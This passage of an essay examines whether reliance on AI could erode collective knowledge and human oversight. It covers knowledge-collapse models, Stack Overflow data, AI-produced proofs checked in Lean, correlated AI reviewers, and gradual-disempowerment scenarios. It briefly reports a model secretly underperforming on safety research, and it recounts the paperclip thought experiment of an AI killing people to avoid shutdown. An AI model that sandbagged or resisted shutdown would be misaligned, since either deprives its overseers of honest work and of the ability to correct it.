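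Such a collapse would begin slowly. If k rises to 26 while the stock is at 6, the stock falls to 5.9 and then 5.8, and takes roughly fifty periods to drop below 2. Someone who saw only the first few periods could reasonably mistake the decline for a harmless adjustment. The model does not specify how many years a period lasts.

An elasticity above 4 seems high for one person studying one subject. In the model, it would mean that someone who doubled her effort would find the next unit of effort less than 19 percent harder than before, and most people tire faster than that. But a community's effort also depends on how many people study a subject at all, and many may leave after a modest fall in the reward. Kallel and El Louadi likewise think collapse would come mainly from people abandoning whole activities, and less from people slightly reducing their effort on each task.

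The figure of 4 also depends on the assumption that twice the effort produces twice the contribution. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let contributions grow with effort raised to a power β, and the critical elasticity becomes 4/β. If most of what is worth sharing comes from unusually deep work, β is above 1 and a trap is possible at a lower elasticity. At β = 2, any elasticity above 2 would be enough.

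### When better advice makes people worse off

In the model, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off in the long run, because they make better decisions about their own cases and lose little general knowledge. Past a certain accuracy, further improvement harms them. People who already have good advice gain little when it gets slightly better, while each loss of general knowledge hurts more because less of it remains. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the most beneficial level of accuracy a "sweet spot". The researchers therefore discuss capping AI accuracy as a policy.

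Better sharing always raises the stock of knowledge, encourages effort, and raises the critical AI accuracy beyond which collapse is the only possible outcome. For very large communities, however, this critical accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share knowledge, so a community would have to square its size to double it. AI may itself improve sharing by making scattered knowledge easier to find, but Acemoglu and colleagues show that this prevents collapse under very accurate AI only if sharing improves exponentially with accuracy, and at a fast enough rate.

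The best accuracy can also be close to the critical accuracy. In very large communities with an elasticity above 4, the best accuracy is more than 80 percent of the critical accuracy. A regulator who aimed for the best outcome but overestimated the critical accuracy by a third could therefore cause the collapse.

In the model, advice about one's own case has no value without general knowledge, so even perfect advice is worthless after a collapse. This assumption is often false for individuals, since a driver can benefit from satellite navigation without knowing the roads. But somebody has to keep the maps up to date, so the assumption is more plausible for a society as a whole.

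### What happened on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The best evidence that people contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers have publicly answered each other's questions since 2008. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared its activity after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with activity on similar platforms that ChatGPT should not have affected. Kallel and El Louadi report the result as a fall of about a quarter, relative to those platforms, within six months.

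The number of questions on Stack Overflow began to fall around 2014, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*, and Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* also places the peak long before generative AI. The fall has been much steeper since ChatGPT. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) extended the trend of the two years before ChatGPT and found that by November 2025 programmers were asking about 80 percent fewer questions than the trend implied. PPC Land, a trade publication, counted 17,938 questions in December 2024 and only 1,442 in July 2026, 99.3 percent below the peak of March 2014.

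The questions that disappeared were mostly easy ones. Han and colleagues had an AI model grade the difficulty of a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7 percent, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. But the total number of questions was much smaller by then, so if these shares held for all the languages in the study, even the number of advanced questions would have fallen by roughly a quarter relative to the earlier trend.

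Easy questions declined mostly in topics on which the site already had plenty of material. One more question about how to write a loop adds almost nothing to the stock of general knowledge, which has probably suffered less than the raw counts suggest. The longer-term harm may be greater, because easy questions were how beginners got started, and some of them would have become the experts who answer hard questions.

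In the worked example above, an 80 percent cut in contributions, from 5 to 1, would lower the stock from 5 to 2.7, and people would be right about general matters 90 percent of the time instead of 97. That would be a serious loss but not a collapse. We should also expect an unusually large fall on Stack Overflow, since software engineering has no licensing system like medicine's to keep its members learning.

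Evidence from Wikipedia is weaker and older. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) took 2,206 popular and recently created articles and asked GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to write an article under each title. They compared the articles it could imitate well with those it could not. Among articles less than six months old, those it could imitate well lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to the others in the year after ChatGPT's release. They also lost about seven monthly edits relative to the others, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

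Activity on the articles ChatGPT can imitate hardly changed in absolute terms, and the gap opened mostly because activity on the other articles rose. Acemoglu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Wikipedia study, cite it as evidence that people read and write less where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Its results on reading support this claim, but its results on writing are only suggestive, and its data end in November 2023.

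A more recent sign comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. *Coding Alone?*, published in May 2026, reports that how much programmers produce is now less closely linked to how much they take part in the site's public exchanges. This is what we would expect if AI preserved people's private output but reduced the public exchanges that come out of it.

### Where the missing effort went

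The programmers who left Stack Overflow may still be working out the same problems elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the figures are equally consistent with shared knowledge having moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it.

In the knowledge-collapse model, though, such a move has nearly the same effect as silence, because a solution in one person's chat history helps nobody else. It could still reach the public if the company that runs the chatbot trained its next AI on the conversation. The chatbot would then pool solutions as the forum used to. How well this works depends on what the conversations contain. A user who gets a wrong answer and later solves the problem alone has no particular reason to tell the chatbot, whereas on a forum somebody might have corrected the answer in public.

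People may also put the time they save into harder problems. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, describes research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li in which Stack Overflow questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent after ChatGPT's launch, or about 10,700 a month. Questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,700 a month.

This is evidence of reinvested effort, and a few new questions may be worth more than many repeated ones. But the increase offset only about a sixth of the lost questions, and it cannot have lasted on that site, which received fewer than 1,700 questions of any kind in July 2026. Programmers may have asked about their new problems publicly elsewhere, but nobody has shown that they did.

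### Whether people would stop learning

Kallel and El Louadi consider elasticity the weak point of the model, because collapse depends on it and Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure it. They expect it to differ greatly between occupations. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, and face legal liability if they stop keeping up. neosimbionte, in *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, adds that people also learn out of curiosity, vanity and love of a craft, and that an accurate chatbot does not remove these motives.

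These are good reasons to doubt a general collapse but weaker reasons to doubt a decline, since more accurate AI lowers the stock of shared knowledge at any elasticity. A licence also requires a doctor to keep learning but doesn't require her to share what she learns. She could attend every compulsory course and still stop writing case reports because an AI had settled her difficult cases.

Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring elasticity by comparing teams or firms that received AI assistants at different times, and counting what their members then shared publicly. Such a study would be valuable, but it could not show directly whether elasticity is above 4. They define elasticity as how strongly effort responds to the accuracy of AI, but the critical value of 4 applies to how strongly effort responds to the reward for that effort. Researchers would also have to measure how much accurate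 AI reduces the reward. And a study of a few years would miss people who never enter a profession because AI has made it less worthwhile.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same kind of learner. Nobody works mainly on general knowledge, and nobody grows old. Real societies include teachers and senior practitioners who maintain existing knowledge for students and apprentices. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped raise children after they had stopped having their own. Teachers and senior practitioners would keep maintaining knowledge even if AI made their own cases easier, and their steady contribution would keep the stock of general knowledge from reaching zero.

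The mathematics partly supports her. In the worked example, a steady contribution of 0.1 holds the stock at 0.95, which is well above zero but far below 5. Her remedy therefore requires many such people. It also requires a way to train their successors, since today's senior practitioners gained their judgement by doing the junior work that people now hand to AI.

Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, thinks the model understates the danger. He argues that modern economies already pay well for predictions about particular people but poorly for checking and sharing knowledge. In Britain's skilled trades, he says, some form of collapse has already happened. He offers no measurements, but his example suggests that knowledge can also decline for reasons unrelated to AI, which could add to AI's effect.

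### When AI adds to general knowledge

The model assumes that AI itself adds nothing to general knowledge, and of its assumptions this one has held up worst. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use, and discoveries made by AI in 2026 have made the assumption even harder to defend. They add that AI could increase how much others learn from each hour of a person's effort, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a publishable report.

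Acemoglu and colleagues deal with part of this in an extension on "synthetic data", meaning data that AI produces without human effort. If AI contributes a fixed amount s in each period, the equation becomes

1/X(next) = 1/(X + c + s) + Σ²

The stock of general knowledge can then no longer settle at zero. If s is 0.1 and people contribute nothing, the stock settles at 0.95, so a collapsed society keeps some general knowledge. More accurate advice still lowers the stock as long as s stays the same.

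But s is unlikely to stay constant. The progress that makes AI advice more accurate probably also makes AI better at research. If s rises quickly enough, the stock can grow even while people contribute less. Acemoglu and colleagues limit their claim to cases where AI cannot fully replace human contributions. They expect AI to produce real novelty mainly where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. Elsewhere, its output could even do damage. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) presents another model, in which AI-generated material degrades the systems that later train on it, and people who each have good reason to use AI end up collectively worse off.

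### Learning again when the advice fails

Kallel and El Louadi also object to the model on the grounds that similar alarms have repeatedly proved false, starting with Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will make people forgetful. But writing and print mainly helped people store and share what others had found out. In the model, better sharing raises the stock of shared knowledge, so the success of writing and print is little evidence against it.

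A more serious challenge is that people may turn to learning for themselves when knowledge runs short. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of a population whose members can learn for themselves or copy others, including an AI. They were studying Rogers' paradox, a result in the theory of cultural evolution that easy copying need not make a population better off, because people who copy find out nothing new. The paradox still held when people could copy an AI, but it disappeared once they could learn for themselves after copying had failed.

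In the knowledge-collapse model, people instead learn less when general knowledge is poor, because nobody can improve their own general knowledge through effort. They can only add a negligible amount to a stock that later people will use. In reality, someone who keeps getting useless advice can open a textbook. If few people still understand a subject, those who do can also charge more for their help, which gives others a reason to study it. The model includes neither textbooks nor a market for expertise, so it leaves out two of the most obvious ways a shortage of knowledge could correct itself.

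Neither is certain to work. People have to notice that the advice is failing, and somebody must still be able to teach them or write the textbook. But the feedback that makes collapse possible is much weaker if enough people respond to failure by learning. The model therefore shows how an erosion of knowledge could feed on itself, but not that it usually would.

### What would count against the model

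Kallel and El Louadi suggest several observations that would undermine the mechanism. One is that people share as much as before in fields where AI is widespread, after accounting for sharing in private channels. Others are that people spend the time they save on work that adds to general knowledge, or that AI adds as much as it displaces. If the theory is right, sharing should also fall most where people care only about the immediate result and least where a profession keeps them engaged, so an equal decline everywhere would count against it. Data from Stack Overflow alone can't test this, but a comparison with case reports in medicine might.

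They attach most importance to the prediction that AI advice will itself get worse because AI systems learn from the same shared stock of knowledge. In Acemoglu and colleagues' original model, however, the accuracy of the advice is fixed, and people's ability to use it deteriorates. AI that stayed accurate would therefore not refute that model. A better test would be a field in which AI was very accurate and people had shared little knowledge for many years. If people's decisions there kept improving, the model would be wrong about that field.

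Even a complete collapse in the model would not by itself be an existential catastrophe. When the stock of shared knowledge reaches zero, people decide as badly as if they had no information, but the model includes no deaths, war or famine. Knowledge can keep declining even after a society gives up AI. In the invented example, a society that gave up AI while its stock was above 2 would return to 8, but one that waited until the stock was below 2 would still sink to zero. However, a steady contribution of 0.1, from teachers, foreign scientists or anyone else, would be enough for a society without AI to recover from any level. The loss would be permanent only if something also cut off every such source.

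## Whether people can still check and correct what AI produces

A society can hold more knowledge than ever and still get worse at noticing its mistakes. On the hospital ward, the warning about the two drugs was reliable because several people could have objected to it. Such people must understand the claim, not all share the same blind spots, and have evidence that doesn't simply repeat it. AI could weaken each of these safeguards. Its effect on understanding has been most visible in mathematics.

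### Proofs without readers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems such as splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Known efficient methods find fairly good splits. The conjecture implies that finding even slightly better ones is "NP-hard", which most computer scientists take to mean that no efficient method exists.

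In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that hardly anyone yet understood any of the 372 proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years trying to prove the conjecture. She found OpenAI's paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule out its approach, and many of its citations were irrelevant. She asked OpenAI's model Astra for a usable statement of what one central construction achieves, and Astra produced it by combining claims from all over the paper.

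Seven weeks later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. To compute the permanent, one picks a number from each row without using any column twice, multiplies these numbers, and adds up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same except that half of the products are subtracted. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

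The determinant of a large table is quick to compute, but the new proofs show that the permanent can't be computed quickly using only additions and multiplications. In Anthropic's version, as Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), computing the permanent of a table with n rows takes at least about exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, since n^k equals exp(k × log n).

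### What a proof checker guarantees

Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with a version in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A person or an AI writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, and a small core program checks whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If every step passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, unless the core program has a bug. Aaronson considers this a much higher standard than journals normally apply. A referee may skip a tedious calculation or trust a famous author, but Lean checks every step, whoever wrote it.

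Lean also makes the length of a proof much less of an obstacle. Anthropic's formal proof of VP ≠ VNP is 73,000 lines long, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The proof of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models has 17.4 million lines, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at a line a second without a break would take about 200 days, but nobody has to read it to know that the proof is valid.

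But somebody still has to read the theorem because, as 新智元 points out, Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Suppose someone mistakenly defined the circuits in VP ≠ VNP so that they could add but not multiply. Such circuits could not compute even ad + bc, so the claim that the permanent has no small circuits would have a very short proof, and Lean would accept it. A mismatch can also be subtler. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers.

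A person can check the statement and its definitions without reading the proof, and for a famous conjecture they are very short compared with a 73,000-line proof. Checking them takes far less work than checking the proof by hand, but it requires someone who knows the subject. A society could therefore manage with few such people in mathematics, provided it kept training them.

Lean also doesn't show why a theorem is true or whether the same idea would solve other problems. Two days after Anthropic released its proof, no mathematician had checked it by hand, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026). Still, to Aaronson, both companies' proofs already seemed to compress something and then apply diagonalisation, one of the oldest techniques in the field.

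People can quickly come to understand what AI produces when they work at it. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a faster algorithm for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points in a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had verified and then simplified the work. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). But in each case interested experts could concentrate on a single result, and OpenAI released 372 results in one day.

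### Making authors explain their work

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, have responded by testing whether authors understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them, so a speaker might be unable to answer basic questions about the result. The conference received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years, and its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or more without new rules. The public list for 2027 gives STOC's total as 1,665. Other fields face similar growth, with submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tripling in a year to 60,000.

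Under the new rules, nobody may be an author on more than five papers. The papers are public and carry their authors' names, and STOC requires authors to disclose any substantial use of AI. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains it. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

A bad talk doesn't make a theorem false, so the rule makes more sense if the conference is meant to maintain a community of people who can answer questions, and not only to select true theorems. The extra work seems manageable, since watching every video would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. The test will work less well if authors learn to give fluent talks about proofs they could not repair.

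arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before peer review, has limited quantity instead. Since 1 October 2026 it has accepted at most two papers a month from each submitter. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the limit as a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

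The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different members submit their papers. Avasthi (2026) objects that how much enters the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have instead of how much science people do. The objection has merit, because a fixed limit also delays good papers. But a record that grows faster than anyone can sort it is harder to correct, and nobody had a better moderation system ready in October. Marchal and colleagues see a risk that AI will even make human critical review obsolete.

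### Intellectual debt

*Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) takes up an idea that the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain proposed in 2019. People incur intellectual debt when they use an answer without knowing why it works. For example, companies sold aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain its effect, which was worthwhile because patients benefited in the meantime.

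Answers that people don't understand become riskier when people combine them or use them in new conditions. Ten drugs make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Someone who knows how each drug works can predict many of the dangerous combinations, while someone who doesn't must test every pair or wait for patients to fall ill. Mathematics is unusually safe in this respect because mathematicians can combine a proved theorem with any other that rests on the same axioms. The 372 proofs are therefore much safer to use without understanding than 372 new drugs would be.

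O'Sullivan thinks the way people take on intellectual debt has changed since ChatGPT. A hospital or bank once had to decide to buy a predictive system and work out what to use it for, whereas people now take on the debt whenever a chatbot drafts something for them. An essay or an analyst's report also used to be evidence that its author understood the subject. Now a manager who receives a well-written report can't assume that anyone in the office could defend it. STOC's videos are an attempt to restore that evidence, but most employers have no equivalent.

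### Ten checkers with one blind spot

Suppose ten people check a draft medical guideline, and each misses 10 percent of the errors. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given error is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. But if all ten paste the draft into the same chatbot, and it misses the same 10 percent every time, one error in ten will remain no matter how many people check.

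Real checkers fall somewhere in between. If each still misses 10 percent of errors, but 2 percent of all errors are ones that everybody misses for the same reason, then two checkers together miss 2.7 percent, while ten or even a thousand miss 2.0 percent. After the first few, adding checkers barely helps, because nearly all the remaining errors are ones that everybody misses.

If ten hospitals switch from their own reviewers to one AI system, they probably lose more independence than they notice, because each still sees itself carrying out a check. People share blind spots too, because they read the same textbooks and believe the same authorities, and copies of one chatbot differ somewhat, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and users phrase questions differently. The switch could be an improvement if the AI missed only 1 percent of errors, but those errors would appear in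 all ten hospitals at once, with no hospital doing things differently for comparison.

Lean is a valuable checker because it works so differently from a language model. A mistake persuasive enough to fool one chatbot may well fool another, but persuasiveness has no effect on Lean. People also cannot assume an AI reviewer will do its best. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse on some safety research without disclosing it.

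### How narrow AI's answers are

Peterson (2025) worries in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* that people will stop encountering unusual knowledge. Language models tend to reproduce the common views in their training data more readily than the rare ones. In his model, people choose between traditional ways of learning and cheaper AI-assisted ones. With his default settings, a 20 percent discount on AI content leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount would.

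The 2.3 figure is derived from assumptions, not measured. Peterson also allows that people can deliberately look for unusual knowledge if they think it worthwhile. It is uncertain whether they will, because it is hard to judge the value of something one never comes across. Losing this knowledge would make errors harder to correct, since corrections often begin with rare cases, such as the first patient on the ward, who did not fit what doctors believed.

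Researchers have begun to measure how narrow AI's answers are. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, put 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics to 27 AI models. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the diversity

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of claims in each group. D is roughly the number of different claims in circulation, after allowing for how common each one is. Four equally common claims give a D of 4. If one claim makes up 97 percent of the total and three others 1 percent each, D is only about 1.2.

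GPT-5 gave the most diverse answers of any model, with an average diversity score of 2,621, but the top 40 results of a web search scored at least 3,110, or 18.7 percent more. Models gave more diverse answers when they could consult web pages first, and larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, answers about local people and events reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one. But diversity rose over successive versions in every model family except Qwen.

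This is encouraging, but it does not rule out the narrowing that Peterson fears. If people move from web search to chatbots, the population as a whole may see fewer different claims even though each new chatbot is more varied than the last. A single user may lose nothing, since hardly anyone reads 40 search results. The measure also counts false claims, so a model that stopped making mistakes could score lower.

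Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, studied which ideas gain or lose prominence by asking 29 models for solutions to climate change. They used 64 versions of the question and repeated each one 50 times. They compared models before and after post-training, when a company teaches a raw model to give helpful and acceptable answers. Earlier research had most consistently identified post-training as the main cause of narrowing the range of ideas. The 2026 study found that narrowing affected which solutions the models presented, and that specialised models could help preserve a wider range.

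They also accept that some narrowing is desirable, because post-training removes abusive and inaccurate answers. They cite research showing that models from different families increasingly resemble one another. Using two companies' chatbots may therefore give less protection than it seems to, although similar answers alone do not prove shared errors, since two models that were always right would also agree.

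### When AI learns from its own output

People publish what chatbots write, and AI companies collect published text to train the next models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. In a process they called model collapse, rare material disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly garbled text.

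Rare material is at risk because a training sample can miss it. Suppose one document in a hundred mentions a drug's unusual side effect. A random sample of 100 documents has a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that missed it would contain no information about the side effect, and neither would a successor trained only on that model's output. Real training collections are vastly larger, so the danger applies to much rarer facts.

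Companies can avoid most of this by keeping the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models did not collapse when AI output was added to the human data instead of replacing it. Complete model collapse is therefore an unlikely route to disaster. But old documents don't cover new diseases or software, so people still have to supply fresh observations. Wright and colleagues add that consulting the web may no longer make answers more diverse if AI-generated pages come to dominate it.

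Keeping old text would not help if the beliefs of the people writing new text had changed. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues suggest that models learn people's beliefs and repeat them back, which makes people more confident in them and more likely to write them down for the next model to learn. This loop could entrench a false belief. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out. The hypothesis predicts such drops, but a new version can also attract different users with different tasks, so the data do not establish that the loop caused the drops.

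Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, offer a mathematical model of such a loop. Let e be the average distortion in people's beliefs and q the distortion in AI output. In each round,

e(next) = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α × e + μ(1 − κ) × q]

q(next) = γ × q + (1 − γ) × e

Here μ is the share of information that people get from AI, and α measures how much they amplify errors by passing them on to each other. Verification and forgetting remove a share δ of all distortion, and regulators filter out a share κ of AI's. The second equation describes retraining, in which γ is the weight of older data. Distortion dies out if

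(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

and grows if the left-hand side is above 1. Take a society where α is 1.2, δ is 0.1 and nobody filters AI output. If a fifth of its information comes from AI, the left-hand side is 1.04 and errors grow. Regulators would have to filter out about a quarter of AI's distortion to stop this.

Bos and Bosi present the loop as a systemic risk, but their equations also imply that AI can reduce the spread of errors. The left-hand side would be 1.08 with no AI, but 0.99 if half of all information came from AI, and errors would then die out. AI helps here because it replaces some of the gossip through which people amplify errors. If α and δ stay fixed, AI can never make a stable society unstable, because the expression in square brackets is a weighted average of α and a number no greater than 1.

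The conclusion changes if people check less when they rely on AI. In a society where α is 1.05 and δ is 0.1, the left-hand side without AI is 0.95, so errors die out. If half of the society's information comes from AI and δ falls to 0.01, the left-hand side rises to 1.01, and errors slowly grow. In this model, then, the main danger from AI is that people stop checking. Bos and Bosi also treat checking as a choice, and assume that each person has more reason to check when others do. A decline in checking could therefore lead to further decline.

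AI can do harm even in a stable society if its output has a constant bias that retraining never removes. With α at 1, δ at 0.1 and no filtering, people end up with 64 percent of the AI's bias when the AI supplies a fifth of their information, and 82 percent when it supplies half.

### Mistakes that AI corrects

AI also finds errors that people have missed. For decades, many computer scientists were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, was 2. This would mean that multiplying two n-by-n tables takes only slightly more than n² steps, compared with about n³ for the schoolbook method. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). The October results also included an answer about quantum computers that was the opposite of what most specialists had expected.

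People who understand a field can then revise their other beliefs. After OpenAI and Anthropic refuted another well-known conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent. (P ≠ NP means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.) He raised his confidence to 96 percent after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Someone who could only look up whether each theorem was true would not know how much one result should change their view of another.

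AI can help reviewers as well as authors. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI tools can make reviewing faster and better, even as papers written almost entirely by AI become more common. STOC offered authors an automated review of their papers before the 2026 deadline. Moshkovitz needed AI's help to read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but with it she could describe the unfamiliar construction within a day. Together with Lean, such tools could make mathematics more reliable than it was when only a few referees read each proof.

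Other subjects have no equivalent of Lean. Nobody can write a formal statement that captures everything doctors want from a treatment guideline, so no program can prove that the guideline is right. The independent check is what happens to patients. Those results may take years to become clear, and somebody has to compare them with the guideline's predictions. A health service could let AI draft and review its guidelines and still catch the errors, as long as it kept running trials and employed enough people who could recognise results that did not fit the predictions.

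## How a slow loss could become an existential catastrophe

If a health service stopped running trials and lost the people who could interpret them, it would make worse decisions, and some patients who could have lived would die. That is still far from an existential catastrophe. Many such failures would have to combine into a worldwide disaster, and something would have to prevent the survivors from ever repairing the damage.

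Dependence on AI might lead to an existential catastrophe in three main ways. Society could become so fragile that a shock makes it collapse. People could lose control of institutions that no longer depend on them. Or people's own judgement could weaken, so that they handle another disaster, such as a pandemic, worse than they otherwise would have.

### A fragile society and a shock

In most stories about AI destroying humanity, a single AI system is responsible. In Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills everyone because people might switch it off and it can turn their bodies into paperclips. Kasirzadeh calls this kind of story the decisive hypothesis. She calls the slower path, in which many smaller harms are followed by a shock, the accumulative hypothesis.

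She compares the decisive and accumulative cases using systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a whole affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads through its connections to other parts, grows as one failure sets off others, and may push the whole system past a threshold. In the decisive case, a single machine starts the disturbance, which reaches almost everything and meets no effective resistance. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems start separate disturbances. Each affects only some parts of society, such as elections or the labour market, and society may partly recover from it, but the damage builds up where the disturbances overlap.

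Kasirzadeh sets her example in 2040. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and American and Chinese blocs run separate technologies and financial systems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, people riot, and distrust hampers every attempt to restore order. Under these conditions, faults in AI systems that used to be minor become serious and spread to healthcare and communications. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

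A simple calculation, which is not Kasirzadeh's, shows why the scenario requires both the long decline and the attack. Suppose each failure causes r further failures on average. As long as r is below 1, a single initial failure leads to 1/(1 − r) failures in total, which is two if r is 0.5, ten if r is 0.9 and a hundred if r is 0.99. If r is above 1, failures can keep multiplying until most of what can fail has failed. Distrust and unemployment raise r, but a cascade also needs a first failure, which the attack provides. The same attack on a society with an r of 0.5 might cause only a month of severe disruption.

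Kasirzadeh's scenario includes polluted information among its causes, but not lost skill. Lost skill would fit easily, because people who can do a job by hand often stop one failure from causing the next. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but many staff carried on with pen and paper while technicians repaired the machines. In a hospital where nobody had ever worked without the software, r would have been higher.

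AI services could also be the first thing to fail. A war could cut off the supply of chips, a company could go bankrupt, or a government could order a service to close. Italy's data protection authority caused a small failure of this kind in spring 2023, when ChatGPT became unavailable there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also turned more to tools for bypassing such blocks, so the recovery doesn't prove that the programmers could manage without AI. The programmers had also had ChatGPT for only four months, too short a time for a profession to lose its skills.

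An outage is disastrous only if people run out of reserves before the service returns or they relearn the work. A country that plans its food deliveries with AI and has two weeks' food in its shops and warehouses can survive a three-day outage even if nobody remembers how to plan deliveries. It can also survive a six-month outage if planners can relearn the job in a week, but if relearning takes a year, the same outage could cause a famine. Copies of AI models on the country's own computers would protect it against a foreign company's bankruptcy, though not against a long blackout.

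The weakest step in this argument is the last one, from collapse to permanent loss. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction or permanent loss. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could be global, but not why it would be permanent. The same connections carried vaccines and genetic data around the world, and most economies recovered within a few years.

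The earlier links have a problem too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI improves without interruption while people lose their influence. A society whose power grids and markets are failing might struggle to improve its AI or even keep it running. That could slow the process weakening the society, although by then people might badly need the AI they had.

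### Institutions that no longer need people

Humanity could also lose its influence without anything collapsing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people fairly well today largely because they depend on them. As AI replaces human work and thought, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them do so. These losses reinforce one another until nobody can reverse them. The idea has since reached the general public through reports such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

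In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labour. Because somebody pays for her work, a person can buy a coffee from farmers, shippers and baristas who have never met her. If AI did that work, companies would not need her labour. Eventually they would not need her as a customer either, since they could sell to other companies run by AI.

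Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police willing to follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that runs on AI to a "rentier state", one that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and can therefore give its citizens less attention. An AI-run state could collect plenty of tax from AI companies and use an automated police force that never refused an order.

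Culture also depends on people, because ideas have always needed human minds to spread. An ideology could do great harm, but one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, shared and responded to most of what was published, a harmful ideology could keep spreading even as the people who believed it suffered.

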